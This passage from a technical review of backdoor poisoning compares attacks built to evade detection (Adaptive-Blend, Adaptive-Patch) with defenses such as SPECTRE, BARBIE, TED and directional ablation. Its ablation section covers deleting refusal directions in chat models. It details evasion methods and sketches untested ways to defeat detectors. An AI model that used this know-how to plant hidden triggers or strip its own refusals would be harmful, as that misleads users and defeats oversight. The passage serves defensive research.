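The first is a set of images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Suppose an image's own features favor its true class over the target class by an amount $m(x)$, and the trigger adds a push $s$ toward the target. In this simplified picture, the model picks the target class when $s > m(x)$. An ordinary attacker gives every triggered image the target label, so training requires $s$ to exceed $m(x)$ but sets no upper limit on it. A triggered truck image that is still labeled "truck" requires $s < m(x)$. The model can then no longer fit its training data by giving the trigger an overwhelming signal, which was one of the suspected causes of the separation.

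The correctly labeled images also keep the model from relying on the trigger alone. The attacker chooses at random which triggered images keep their labels, so no simple rule separates them from the relabeled ones. To fit both sets, the model has to combine the trigger with details of the individual images. Qi and colleagues therefore expect the activation of a poisoned image to be a more even mixture of trigger and ordinary content. They tested this intuition through the attack's effects on defenses, not by examining what the model had learned.

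TaCT, the source-specific attack of Tang and colleagues, also includes correctly labeled triggered images, but SPECTRE still caught all of its poison. TaCT's trigger works on one class and fails on others, which is a consistent rule that a model can learn. The random labels of Qi and colleagues follow no such rule, which probably explains much of the difference in detection. Adding the varied triggers described below did little to hide TaCT's poison, and SPECTRE still removed at least 90% of it.

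Correctly labeled images work against the attacker by teaching the model to ignore the trigger some of the time. The other ingredient, a weakened trigger, makes up for this. The attacker puts weakened versions of the trigger in the poisoned training images and saves the full version for the finished model. Training limits the weak trigger's effect on the model, but the full trigger has a stronger effect and can still produce the attacker's chosen label. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) had already proposed weaker triggers in training, to hide them from people who look at the images.

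The weakened versions also differ from one image to the next, so the poisoned images are less likely to cluster. This hinders a defender who relies on averages. In an idealized case where $k$ versions of the trigger each move activations by a distance $d$, in directions at right angles to each other, the average of the poisoned group moves by only $d/\sqrt{k}$. The poison also spreads over $k$ directions, so no single direction contains all of it. In a real network the directions would partly overlap, which would weaken the effect.

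Qi and colleagues built two attacks on this plan. Adaptive-Blend modifies the Blend attack, which mixes a faint picture into the whole image. Each poisoned training image gets randomly chosen parts of that picture, and the attacker later uses all of it. Adaptive-Patch uses several different small patches. Each poisoned training image gets one of them, partly transparent, and the attacker later combines them and makes them fully visible. *TED-LaST* (2025), which proposes a later defense, calls the plan's two ingredients "Laundry" and "Slow Release".

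### Results against the four dataset filters

The main test repeats the earlier comparison of six ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, with the same number of relabeled images. The table shows the percentage of relabeled images that each defense removed and the ASR of the model retrained on the remaining data.

| Defense | Adaptive-Blend removed | ASR afterward | Adaptive-Patch removed | ASR afterward |
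|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5 | – | 97.5 |
| Spectral signatures | 13.3 | 62.0 | 10.0 | 93.1 |
| Activation clustering | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 | 97.5 |
| SCAn | 0.0 | 78.2 | 0.0 | 97.5 |
| SPECTRE | 6.9 | 69.0 | 0.0 | 94.8 |

SPECTRE's result is the most striking because it had removed at least 96% of the poison in each of the six ordinary attacks. Silhouette scores were 0.11 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.09 for Adaptive-Patch, compared with 0.26 for Blend and 0.47 for BadNet. A low silhouette score doesn't rule out a clear difference along one direction, but SPECTRE searches for such directions and also failed. The poisoned models' accuracy on clean images stayed within half a percentage point of an unpoisoned model's.

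The comparison seems fair to the defenses. Qi and colleagues ran each one on models trained with and without random flips and crops of the images, and reported whichever result was better for the defender. The adaptive attacks use more triggered images in total because they add correctly labeled ones. But when the researchers gave the ordinary attacks as many poisoned images as Adaptive-Blend uses in total, SPECTRE still removed nearly all of them. When they tested the patches of Adaptive-Patch without the correctly labeled images, the ASR was 100%, but SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poison, compared with none when those images were included.

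### What the attacker gives up

Adaptive-Blend has an ASR of 76.5%, compared with 89.0% for plain Blend, the attack it is based on. Qi and colleagues measured how each component of Adaptive-Blend affects this trade-off by removing one at a time.

| Version of the attack | ASR (%) | Removed by SPECTRE (%) | ASR afterward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Blend | 89.0 | 96.4 | 5.7 |
| Only varied, weaker triggers | 89.0 | 67.3 | 9.1 |
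| Only correctly labeled triggered images | 52.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Both | 76.5 | 6.9 | 69.0 |

Weaker and varied triggers don't lower the attack success rate (ASR), but they leave two thirds of the poison detectable. Correctly labeled images hide much more of it, but they cut the ASR to about half unless the attacker uses the stronger trigger at test time. Combining the two hides the poison better than either does alone and recovers a good part of the lost success rate.

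Adding more correctly labeled images makes the poisoned images harder to detect but the attack less successful. As Qi and colleagues added more of them, SPECTRE's removal rate went to zero and the ASR kept falling, to 56.5% with three times the usual number. When they added such images to M-Way, an existing attack whose triggers are scattered single pixels, SPECTRE's removal rate fell from 64% to 10%, and the ASR before any defense fell from 87.7% to 73.8%.

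The attack also works only when the number of poisoned images is within a limited range. With a third of the usual number, Adaptive-Blend's ASR was just 18.1%, though Adaptive-Patch still reached 75.1%. With 1,000 relabeled images, both attacks became much easier to detect. Qi and colleagues explain that the trigger becomes a statistically important pattern in the data, so the model learns a strong signal for it despite the correctly labeled images. This fits the condition that Tran and colleagues proved for spectral signatures, where the required gap falls from about 14$\sigma$ with 150 images to about 6$\sigma$ with 1,000. However, using fewer images doesn't hide an attack by itself, since SPECTRE removed 84% of the poison from a plain Blend attack with only 50 images.

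### How well the attacks carry over to other data

On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, SPECTRE removed all of plain Blend's poisoned images but none of Adaptive-Blend's. Adaptive-Blend's attack success rate was 60.8%, compared with 93.1% for plain Blend. Qi and colleagues had to strengthen the triggers for this dataset.

The evidence from traffic signs is less clear. Spectral signatures removed 43% of the relabeled images in Adaptive-Blend and 74% in Adaptive-Patch, but also discarded 18% and 25% of the clean images. SPECTRE removed none of the relabeled images in either attack, but it also missed plain Blend on this dataset, so its failure is weak evidence about the adaptive design. Results also varied with the network. On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures removed more than half of the poison from both attacks with VGG-16, but about 3% with MobileNet-V2. SPECTRE removed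 none in any of these four cases. Qi and colleagues don't give the ASR after retraining for them, and a backdoor often still works when half the poison remains.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), an independent comparison of ten attacks on four datasets, found larger problems. With few poisoned images, Adaptive-Patch had an ASR of 92.2% on CIFAR-10 but less than 3% on each of the other three datasets. Adaptive-Blend did better, with 87.9% on CIFAR-10, about 82% on two of the others and 54.4% on Imagenette. Qi and colleagues had reached 85.7% with Adaptive-Patch on Imagenette after strengthening the triggers and adding more poison. An attacker therefore probably has to tune this attack for each dataset, which is harder for someone who can't see the rest of the training data.

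These failures also show that an attack can have a low silhouette score without having hidden a working backdoor. Adaptive-Patch scored −0.05 on Imagenette, where its ASR was 0.6%. The triggered images lay among the clean ones because the model hadn't learned the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, where both adaptive attacks worked, Tajalli and colleagues confirmed the original finding. The silhouette scores were 0.15 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.05 for Adaptive-Patch, compared with 0.28 for plain Blend and 0.36 for BadNets.

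### Differences that remain

Qi and colleagues also tested how well a defender who knew which images were poisoned could separate them from the clean ones. They used the labels to train a support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best separates two groups. The poisoned and clean images were much closer to this boundary than in the ordinary attacks, but their distributions still differed. The plots appear to show the same images used to find the boundary, so chance may account for some of the remaining difference. Qi and colleagues treat the difference as real and leave open whether an attacker with access only to the data could ever make the groups indistinguishable.

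They measured the poisoned training images, which carry the weakened trigger. The inputs that later activate the backdoor carry the full trigger, which might make them stand out more by pushing them harder toward the target class. Tajalli and colleagues computed silhouette scores from training images, but they also used Doan and colleagues' method to measure the distance between clean and triggered test images. On CIFAR-10 with few poisoned images, this distance was 2.10 for Adaptive-Blend and 1.91 for Adaptive-Patch, compared with 2.08 for plain Blend, so by this measure the full trigger is hardly hidden. The comparison is imperfect because the method measures distance along the class-score directions, and any trigger that changes the model's answer moves activations along them. Still, a low silhouette score for the training images is not evidence that a defender would miss triggered inputs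 at run time.

Defenders can also look for the trigger's effects instead of examining how activations group. Qi and colleagues tried several such defenses on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR of Adaptive-Patch to 2.2% but left Adaptive-Blend at 72.4%, probably because it searches for small patches. Neural attention distillation, which retrains the model to imitate a copy fine-tuned on clean images, reduced the ASRs of the two attacks to 19.5% and 9.5%, but also lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. A run-time filter called STRIP overlays other pictures on an input and checks whether the model's prediction stays unusually stable. It flagged 99.9% of inputs with the full Adaptive-Patch trigger but only 7.4% of those with Adaptive-Blend. An attacker can evade STRIP by using a weaker trigger, but when Qi and colleagues did this to reduce detection to 5.3%, the ASR fell to 25.6%.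 More recently, *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports 98% detection accuracy on Adaptive-Blend.

Individual neurons can also reveal the backdoor. Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, measured how much each neuron's output changes when the trigger is added to an image. Attacks designed to hide in the image or in the activations still produced a few neurons that reacted far more strongly than the rest. A defender needs the trigger to make this measurement, but some pruning and fine-tuning methods find such neurons without it.

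Nine of these methods varied widely in how well they worked against an Adaptive-Blend model with an ASR of 99.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images left the ASR at 98.7%, and pruning neurons with unusually large weights left it at 99.6%. But fine-tuning the model while pushing its features away from their original values lowered the ASR to 1.2% and reduced accuracy only from 92.7% to 90.9%. The share of poison in the model's training data was far above the level at which Qi and colleagues found that the attack was no longer well hidden, so this backdoor may have been easier to remove than a carefully hidden one. The result also depends on the implementation. Tajalli and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of Xu and colleagues, used the same dataset, network design and share of poison but measured an ASR of only 53.9% for Adaptive-Blend before any defense.

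## Have image defenses found a signal that adaptive attacks leave behind?

Qi and colleagues designed Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch to defeat filters that check whether poisoned images group together in one late layer. Two defenses from 2025 measure something else. BARBIE measures how easily one activation overrides another and uses this to classify the whole model as clean or backdoored. TED-LaST follows each input through many layers and flags suspicious inputs as they arrive.

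### BARBIE: how easily one activation overrides another

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, consider a defender who has downloaded a classifier and has no images at all, clean or triggered. The attacker controlled the whole training process. The defender cuts the network at a middle layer. Let $f_c$ be the part after the cut, which turns an activation into a label. Let $v_b$ be an activation that $f_c$ labels as class $b$, and $v_k$ one that it labels as class $k$. The relative competition score is the smallest share of $v_k$ that changes the label of a mixture from $b$ to $k$:

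$$\text{RCS}_{b \to k} = \min\{\beta : f_c((1-\beta)\,v_b + \beta\, v_k) = k\}.$$

A score of 0.3 means that a mixture with 30% of $v_k$ already gets the label $k$, so a higher score means that $v_b$ is harder to override. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a stop sign with a trigger that makes the model read it as "turn right". They mix the triggered sign's activation with that of an ordinary stop sign and look for the point where the two labels are equally likely. A backdoor has to change the model's answer while changing the image very little, so they expect triggered activations to have an abnormal influence on the output wherever they lie in activation space.

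In a first experiment on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues computed scores from real activations. The target class averaged 0.52 in a clean model and 0.65 in a model with an ordinary patch backdoor, whose activations were unusually hard to override. With Adaptive-Patch, the average was abnormally low, at 0.35. They attribute this to triggered activations that work only in combination with particular images. This fits the design of Adaptive-Patch, in which correctly labeled images keep the trigger's signal from becoming overwhelming.

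A defender without images has to construct the activations:

1. For each class, search for an activation that $f_c$ assigns to that class with high confidence. This is the class's ordinary activation.
2. Repeat the search while also pushing down the scores of all other classes. The result, the isolated activation, is meant to exaggerate whatever the backdoor has added to the target class.
3. For every pair of classes, mix the isolated activation of one with the ordinary activation of the other and record the score.
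4. Summarize the table of scores with a set of indicators, such as each class's average and the spread of all the scores.
5. Compute the same indicators for models known to be clean, widen the range of their values somewhat, and flag any model that falls outside it.

The last step is demanding because the defender needs clean models of the same design, though no data. The main tests used about 60 such models for each dataset.

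Zhang and colleagues trained 200 backdoored models for each attack on each of four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, Imagenette and GTSRB. BARBIE detected at least 99.6% of the models with Adaptive-Patch or Adaptive-Blend, and wrongly flagged 0.3% to 3.7% of clean models. On two other datasets, with 100 and 200 classes, it detected all the models with these two attacks and wrongly flagged 5.3% and 5.5% of clean models. On CIFAR-10, FreeEagle, an earlier method that also works without data, detected 60% of the Adaptive-Patch models and 39% of the Adaptive-Blend models.

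BARBIE detected some older attacks less reliably than the adaptive ones. It caught 84% of CIFAR-10 models with a blended trigger that works on only one source class, and 85% of Imagenette models with a photo-filter trigger limited in the same way.

These rates also depend on choices a real defender might find hard to make. One setting controls how hard the search in step 2 pushes down the other classes. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 increased average detection on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 97%, but a defender with no backdoored models to practice on couldn't measure that effect. When the reference models came from a different dataset, average detection was between 79% and 95%, with false positive rates of 0.9% to 6.5%. That test did not include Adaptive-Patch or Adaptive-Blend.

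### Did any attacker target BARBIE itself?

Adaptive-Patch and Adaptive-Blend are older than BARBIE, so their designers could not have prepared for it. Zhang and colleagues therefore built two attacks to evade their own defense. During training, the first penalizes the squared distance between triggered activations and those of clean images from the target class. The second spreads the triggered activations apart, so that the search in steps 1 and 2 is less likely to find them. BARBIE detected at least 99.7% of the backdoored models in every version of both attacks, with the same false positive rates as before.

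The attack that spreads activations apart targets a specific part of BARBIE. The distance-penalty attack belongs to the same family as the earlier attacks by Tan and Shokri and their successors. Neither attack includes the relative competition score in its training objective, so neither shows what happens when an attacker tries to make that score look normal.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the score is hard to manipulate because it reflects a backdoor's purpose, changing the output. But a working backdoor only requires that real triggered inputs get the target label, and the score depends on mixtures of activations that real images would rarely, if ever, produce. An attacker who controls training may therefore be able to change how the later layers treat those mixtures without weakening the backdoor. The first experiment also suggests a range of scores that would escape detection, since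 an ordinary patch scored too high and Adaptive-Patch too low. This attack is conjectural, and matching every indicator at once could be difficult.

Stronger concealment may also reduce detection even when the attacker ignores the score. DRUPE attacks image encoders, networks that turn images into activations for other people's classifiers. It reduces the sliced Wasserstein distance between triggered and clean activations, a measure that compares the two groups along many directions. BARBIE detected 74% of the DRUPE models when the classifier classified house numbers and 86% when it classified traffic signs, with false positive rates just under 6%. It detected 98% and 99% for BadEncoder, an attack without this concealment.

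### TED: following an input through the layers

TED-LaST extends topological evolution dynamics (TED), which Mo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (2023). TED builds on the fact that a truck with a trigger still looks like a truck. If the target class is "deer", the truck's activation should lie near those of other trucks in the early layers and move toward those of deer only in later ones. A real deer's activation should stay reasonably close to those of other deer in every layer.

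The defender needs a small set of clean, labeled images and access to the activations at every layer. To check an input, the defender first notes the class $c$ that the model predicts. At each layer $\ell$, they sort the clean images by the distance between their activations and the input's, then find the first one that belongs to class $c$:

$$R_\ell(x) = \min\{k : \text{the } k\text{th nearest clean image belongs to class } c\}.$$

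Suppose the model labels an image of a truck that contains the trigger as a deer. At an early layer, the 30 nearest images might all be trucks and cars, so the nearest deer has rank 31. At the last layer, the nearest image may be a deer, which gives rank 1. The list of ranks for all the layers is the input's trajectory. Ranks are easier to compare across layers than distances, because layers differ in size and scale, and a distance of 5 may be large in one layer and small in another.

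The defender then uses principal component analysis to find the few directions along which the trajectories of clean images vary most, and reconstructs each new trajectory from those directions alone. If the reconstruction error is above a threshold, the defender flags the input. Unlike the filters for cleaning datasets, TED can therefore use evidence from a middle layer even when the groups overlap in the final layer.

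Mo and colleagues tested TED against their own attack, SSDT. Its trigger works on only one source class, as in TaCT, and a second network generates a different trigger for every image. The attacker controls training and knows the earlier defenses. The ASR was 98% to 99.5% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. With 1,000 clean images and a threshold set to flag 5% of clean inputs, TED detected every triggered input on which the attack worked, on all three datasets. It wrongly flagged 4.6% to 5.5% of ordinary images, and 0.9% to 4.0% of images that carried a trigger but came from classes the trigger doesn't affect. SCAn detected 44% of the triggered inputs on MNIST and 36.5% on CIFAR-10, but 99.5% on GTSRB.

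Half of the images in this test were triggered. If only one input in a thousand were triggered, a 5% false positive rate would produce about 50 false alarms for each triggered input caught. That might be acceptable where a person can review the flagged inputs, but not for a system that has to act on every image immediately.

Mo and colleagues aimed their new attack, SSDT, at the defenses that came before TED. They treat an attacker who knows about TED as a separate case.

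### What TED-LaST adds

Adaptive attacks can distort the trajectories that TED depends on. *TED-LaST*, named after three poisoning tricks ("Laundry", "Slow Release" and "Target mapping"), therefore makes two changes to TED.

The defender fits a separate detector for each class, so the detector for deer, for example, needs to accept only the trajectories of clean deer images. Clean images of easily confused classes may have poor ranks in several layers, while those of distinctive classes have good ranks in almost every layer. A single detector for all classes would have to accept both patterns, so a triggered input could pass because its trajectory resembles that of a clean image from another class.

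The other change is to give more weight to the informative layers. An adaptive attack may disturb only a few layers, and only slightly, so ordinary variation in the rest can hide it. The added weight makes a disturbance in those few layers count for more in the final score.

The tests used CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and set the detection threshold to allow 5% false positives. The attacks included Adaptive-Blend, Adaptive-Patch and "enhanced" versions that add target mapping, which varies the malicious task the model learns. TED-LaST detected attacks that had evaded TED. The paper reports precision (the share of flagged inputs that are triggered) and the F1 score. Both depend on how many triggered inputs the test contains, so they can't be compared directly with BARBIE's detection rates.

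Although the enhanced attacks are harder than the originals, they recombine known ways of poisoning data. They assume an attacker who knows a good deal about defenses in general, but none of them optimizes the model or the trigger to produce normal ranks under TED-LaST's detectors and weights.

### A later test of TED

*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the original TED with far fewer clean images, but did not test TED-LaST. Two of the researchers had also helped develop TED, so the test was not fully independent. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random triggered input gets a higher anomaly score than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

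| Dataset | Clean images per class | Adaptive-Patch, TED | Adaptive-Patch, TED++ | Adaptive-Blend, TED | Adaptive-Blend, TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.836 | 0.993 | 0.760 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.864 | 0.996 | 0.623 | 0.931 |
| GTSRB | 20 | 0.935 | 0.984 | 0.898 | 0.996 |
| GTSRB | 5 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.969 |

TED performed poorly against Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10, although Qi and colleagues published that attack before TED existed. An attack can therefore defeat a defense that the attack's designers knew nothing about. The comparison put TED at a disadvantage, because it had 1,000 clean images in its own tests but only 50 here in the setting with five per class.

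Le and colleagues attribute the failure to using ranks alone. A triggered image can move far away from all the clean images, still have a deer as its nearest neighbor, and so get the best possible rank. TED++ therefore adds a check on distance. At each layer, the defender estimates how far apart neighboring clean images of a class usually are. If an input is farther than that from the nearest image of its predicted class, it automatically gets the worst rank.

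Le and colleagues conclude from the success of TED++ that Qi and colleagues were not entirely right about latent separability, because most layers still separate triggered inputs from clean ones. The two findings are compatible. Qi and colleagues tried to hide poisoned training images, which carry a weakened trigger, from filters that read a late layer. TED++ uses many layers to examine inputs that carry the full trigger, and the attack was not designed to hide those inputs.

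These backdoors may also have been less well hidden than the originals. STRIP missed most Adaptive-Blend inputs in the tests by Qi and colleagues, but detected the same attack with an AUROC of 0.91 in the tests by Le and colleagues. Le and colleagues also reported an ASR about ten points higher, at 87%, which suggests a stronger trigger signal.

### Old adaptive attacks and new ones

An attack is adaptive only in relation to a particular defense. Adaptive-Blend is an adaptive attack on SPECTRE, but for BARBIE or TED-LaST it is just another existing attack. Testing a new defense against it is worthwhile, because a defense that fails is already obsolete. Passing shows that hiding the backdoor from the old statistic did not also hide it from the new one. It does not show how the defense would do against an attacker who knows how it works.

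Earlier results give a reason for caution. When Xia and colleagues used a penalty to hide a backdoor at only the last hidden layer, activation clustering could still find it at an earlier layer. After they applied the penalty there too, activation clustering could no longer find it.

An attacker who targets TED or its successors faces a constraint. If the model is to classify ordinary trucks correctly, its representation of a triggered truck has to change from truck-like to deer-like somewhere between the first layer and the last. The attacker may be able to choose where. In the plots by Le and colleagues, clean and triggered images are indistinguishable by rank in the earliest layers and again near the end, so the signal comes from the layers between. If the change happened where even clean images have erratic ranks, these methods would have less to detect. All nine attacks used to test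 TED++ came from earlier work, so it has not been tested against an attacker who tries this.

Combining BARBIE with a method that follows trajectories would make the attacker's task harder, because normal competition scores don't guarantee normal ranks. Hiding from both might also lower the backdoor's success rate, as hiding from SPECTRE did for Adaptive-Blend. The size of the drop would have to be measured, and it probably depends on whether the attacker controls training or only part of the data.

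## What must hold for removing a direction to remove a backdoor?

Directional ablation requires computing only two averages and a projection, with no retraining. It relies on different assumptions from latent separability, so an attack may evade every detector but fail against ablation, or survive ablation but be detected.

### From two averages to an edited model

Suppose the defender knows the trigger and records one layer's activations for $n$ clean inputs $x_i$ and for the same inputs with the trigger, $\tau(x_i)$. The difference in means is

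$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h(\tau(x_i)) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h(x_i), \qquad r = \frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|},$$

where $r$ is the same vector scaled to length one. The two groups can also contain unrelated inputs, but then $\delta$ includes any other difference between them. Directional ablation replaces each activation with

$$h' = h - r\,(r \cdot h).$$

For example, if $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (5, 0)$, the component of $h$ along $r$ is 3. Subtracting $3r$ from $h$ leaves $(3.2, -2.4)$, whose component along $r$ is zero.

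Weight orthogonalization makes the edit permanent. A layer adds a vector $Wz$ to the residual stream, where $z$ is the layer's internal result and $W$ its output matrix. The defender replaces this matrix with

$$W' = (I - r r^{\top})\,W.$$

The layer then adds $W'z = Wz - r\,(r \cdot Wz)$, which has no component along $r$. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* lists what the defender has to edit: the token and position embeddings, the attention and MLP output matrices, and any output biases. Making all of these orthogonal to the same $r$ is equivalent to ablating $r$ at every layer and token. Any that the defender leaves unedited can still add a component along $r$.

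Each layer and token position gives its own candidate for $r$. "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" computed these candidates from averages over 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then tested them on separate prompts to find the one refusal depended on. It chose the candidate that best suppressed refusal when deleted and best caused it when added, with little effect on anything else.

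### Three conditions

For ablation to remove a backdoor cleanly, three things must be true:

- The defender can estimate the direction from the inputs available.
- The backdoor depends on the direction, so that it stops working without it.
- The model's clean behavior does not depend on the direction.

None of these conditions guarantees the others. The backdoor may depend on a direction that doesn't appear in the averages, or a direction that is clear in the averages may have no effect on the output.

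The accuracy of the estimated direction depends partly on sample size. Suppose activations have $d$ entries that vary independently between inputs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each group contains $n$ inputs unrelated to those in the other. The error in $\delta$ is then typically about $\sigma\sqrt{2d/n}$ long, or about 8$\sigma$ with 4,000 entries and 128 inputs per group. If the true shift has the same length, the estimate will be about 45 degrees off. Deleting a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the true one leaves a fraction $\sin^2\theta$ of the original shift, which here is half. Tan and Shokri's attack on pruning showed that later layers can amplify a much weaker signal. Using matched inputs greatly reduces the error because each input's own content cancels out.

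A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, can't show whether the backdoor causally depends on the direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a single-direction edit on three chat models. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero on OLMo and from 100% to zero on Qwen, but only from 90% to 47.5% on Llama. Probes were 100% accurate on all three models before and after the edit, so the information was still present even in the two models that had stopped refusing.

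Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, found that the direction that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was the worst one to delete. Such a direction gives extra weight to entries that vary little between inputs, even if the trigger barely moves them. Deleting it can therefore leave most of the trigger's shift in place, whereas the difference in means gives the direction of the average shift.

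Some behaviors depend on more than one direction. In one of Dang and Ngo's tests, ablation removed the opening refusal from Gemma-2-9B's answers, but 116 of 240 answers still deflected the request later on, and no single direction they tried controlled that later stage. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of refusal in two chat models. One direction was enough to control refusals that came from safety training, but deleting even five directions did not reliably stop refusals that came from a prompt instruction to refuse everything. Both kinds look much the same to a user, so a backdoor's output is a poor guide to how many directions the backdoor uses.

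### When clean inputs also use the direction

Ablation leaves an activation unchanged only if $r \cdot h$ is already zero. Suppose activations have a component along $r$ of about 5 on clean inputs and about 7 on triggered inputs. Setting both to zero removes the difference of about 2, but it also moves every clean activation by about 5.

Dang and Ngo studied this problem at the last layer of language models, where the effect of ablation has an exact formula. Deleting $r$ there changes the scores of all next tokens by a fixed pattern, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between $h$ and $r$. The formula correctly predicted the first token of the edited model's answer for 96.1% of prompts. At this layer, activations for all kinds of text share a large common component. If $r$ overlaps with it, the edit changes ordinary answers and may also change the target behavior too little, since part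 of $r$ points in the wrong direction. Ordinary ablation made half of Gemma-2-9B's answers degenerate into repetition. Removing the common component from $r$ before ablation reduced that to 1%.

Another remedy is to set the component to its clean average (5 in the example above) instead of zero. On most models, this removed refusal at least as effectively. But on the three models where $r$ overlapped most with the common component, the share of answers to harmless prompts that changed substantially was 39 to 46 percentage points higher than with Dang and Ngo's method.

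According to their analysis, if a behavior has only a small component along every direction that clean inputs don't use, no single-direction edit can remove it without damaging clean behavior, because a stronger edit increases both effects in proportion. They tested this with emotional tone, which is spread over a whole text. Deleting a direction changed the most likely next token for 70% to 97% of refusal prompts but only 5% to 15% of emotion prompts. At triple strength, the edit removed 60% of the emotion's vocabulary but lowered the judged emotion by only 19 points, and it altered more than half of unrelated answers. A backdoor that inserts one fixed line of code is probably more like refusal, and one that makes a model subtly hostile more like an emotion.

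### Inseparable from what?

Latent separability concerns the difference between triggered trucks and real deer, which adversarial embedding can remove. A defender with matched inputs instead uses the difference between trucks with the trigger and the same trucks without it. That difference has to remain at the last layer of a classifier.

Consider one source class $y$ (truck) and a target class $t$ (deer). A linear last layer gives each class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot h + b_c$. If the model labels a clean truck $x$ correctly, then

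$$w_y \cdot h(x) + b_y > w_t \cdot h(x) + b_t.$$

If the attack succeeds on the same truck, then

$$w_t \cdot h(\tau(x)) + b_t > w_y \cdot h(\tau(x)) + b_y.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the constants and gives

$$(w_t - w_y) \cdot \big(h(\tau(x)) - h(x)\big) > 0.$$

Every successful attack therefore moves the activation a positive distance along the same vector, $w_t - w_y$. If the defender uses only trucks on which the attack works, the average distance is positive, so $\delta$ can't be zero. This holds however the attacker trained the model, even with a penalty that makes triggered trucks match real deer perfectly.

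Such a match means that deleting $\delta$ also harms the model's performance on clean inputs, because the backdoor uses the same direction as a legitimate class. If the activations of triggered trucks have the same distribution as those of clean deer, then $\delta$ is the average activation of clean deer minus that of clean trucks. Deleting it gives the two classes the same average activation, and so the same average score for deer relative to truck. The model then can't classify every clean truck and every clean deer correctly. Kim and colleagues found a partial overlap of this kind in language models, between backdoor directions and refusal, so plain deletion also made the models comply with more harmful requests.

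He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this conflict in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They considered a task label that tends to occur with the attribute to be erased, as "deer" does with the trigger in a poisoned dataset. An edit that removes all linear information about the attribute from the data as a whole must either remove the linear signal for the task too or leave information about the attribute among examples with the same task label. Their medical test used chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute was a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After erasure, a check on all patients together found less information about the tube than the diagnosis alone would reveal, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

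For a backdoor, matched inputs remove part of the conflict, since the clean and triggered groups then contain the same trucks. They can't remove all of it at the last layer, because the backdoor's purpose is to produce the deer score. It may be better to intervene at an earlier layer, if the model has detected the trigger there but hasn't yet turned it into evidence for deer. But the layers that follow are nonlinear, so the proof that $\delta$ is not zero no longer applies.

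That proof also depends on having a single source class. Suppose the activation is one number, with trucks at $-1$, ships at $1$ and deer at $0$. Let the scores be $-h$ for truck, $h$ for ship and a constant 0.5 for deer, so the model picks deer when $h$ is between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. A trigger that moves trucks and ships to 0 makes the model classify both as deer. The trucks move by $+1$ and the ships by $-1$, so the average shift is zero if there are equal numbers of each. A defender who computes $\delta$ separately for each class will find the shift, but deleting this axis would make the model classify every clean truck and ship as a deer too.

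A language model's last layer works similarly, with tokens in place of classes. The argument applies to prompts whose responses would ordinarily start with the same token and that the trigger makes start with another. Prompts whose responses ordinarily start with different tokens are like inputs from different source classes, and their shifts might cancel.

### A direction that averages can't find

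At earlier layers, $\delta$ can be zero even within what looks like one class. For example, the class might contain two kinds of input, A and B, and the trigger might reverse the sign of the first number in a two-number activation. A small MLP later in the model can then activate the backdoor when the two numbers have opposite signs.

| Input | Activation | After deleting the first axis | After deleting the diagonal $(1,1)$ |
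|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | $(1, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| Clean B | $(-1, -1)$ | $(0, -1)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| Triggered A | $(-1, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(-1, 1)$ |
| Triggered B | $(1, -1)$ | $(0, -1)$ | $(1, -1)$ |

Both groups have an average of $(0, 0)$, so the difference in means is zero and the defender has no direction to delete. Yet deleting the first axis makes each triggered input identical to its clean version, so every later computation gives the same result for both. Inputs A and B remain distinct, so clean behavior that relies on that distinction can continue. Deleting a single direction is therefore enough to remove this backdoor, but the difference in means fails to find that direction. Deleting the second axis would also make the two groups coincide. Deleting any other direction leaves some difference between them, and deleting the diagonal leaves the backdoor fully working.

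With real data, random variation would keep $\delta$ from being exactly zero. Scaling it to length one would then produce a normal-looking $r$ that pointed in an arbitrary direction, so a defender should check the length of $\delta$ before scaling it.

The defender can recover the right axis by separating the two kinds of input. The shift is $(-2, 0)$ for A and $(2, 0)$ for B, and either one gives the first axis. He et al. describe the simplest form of this pattern, in which one random bit records the task, another records the attribute, and the activation records only whether the two are equal. The activation alone then carries no information about the attribute, but anyone who also knows the task can work out the attribute exactly.

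A defender with matched inputs doesn't need to know which groups exist. They can collect the individual shifts and find the direction along which these are largest, regardless of sign. In the example, this direction is the first axis. Wang and colleagues used this calculation, a singular value decomposition without subtracting the average, as one of their ways to find refusal directions.

### A trigger that uses a different axis for each group

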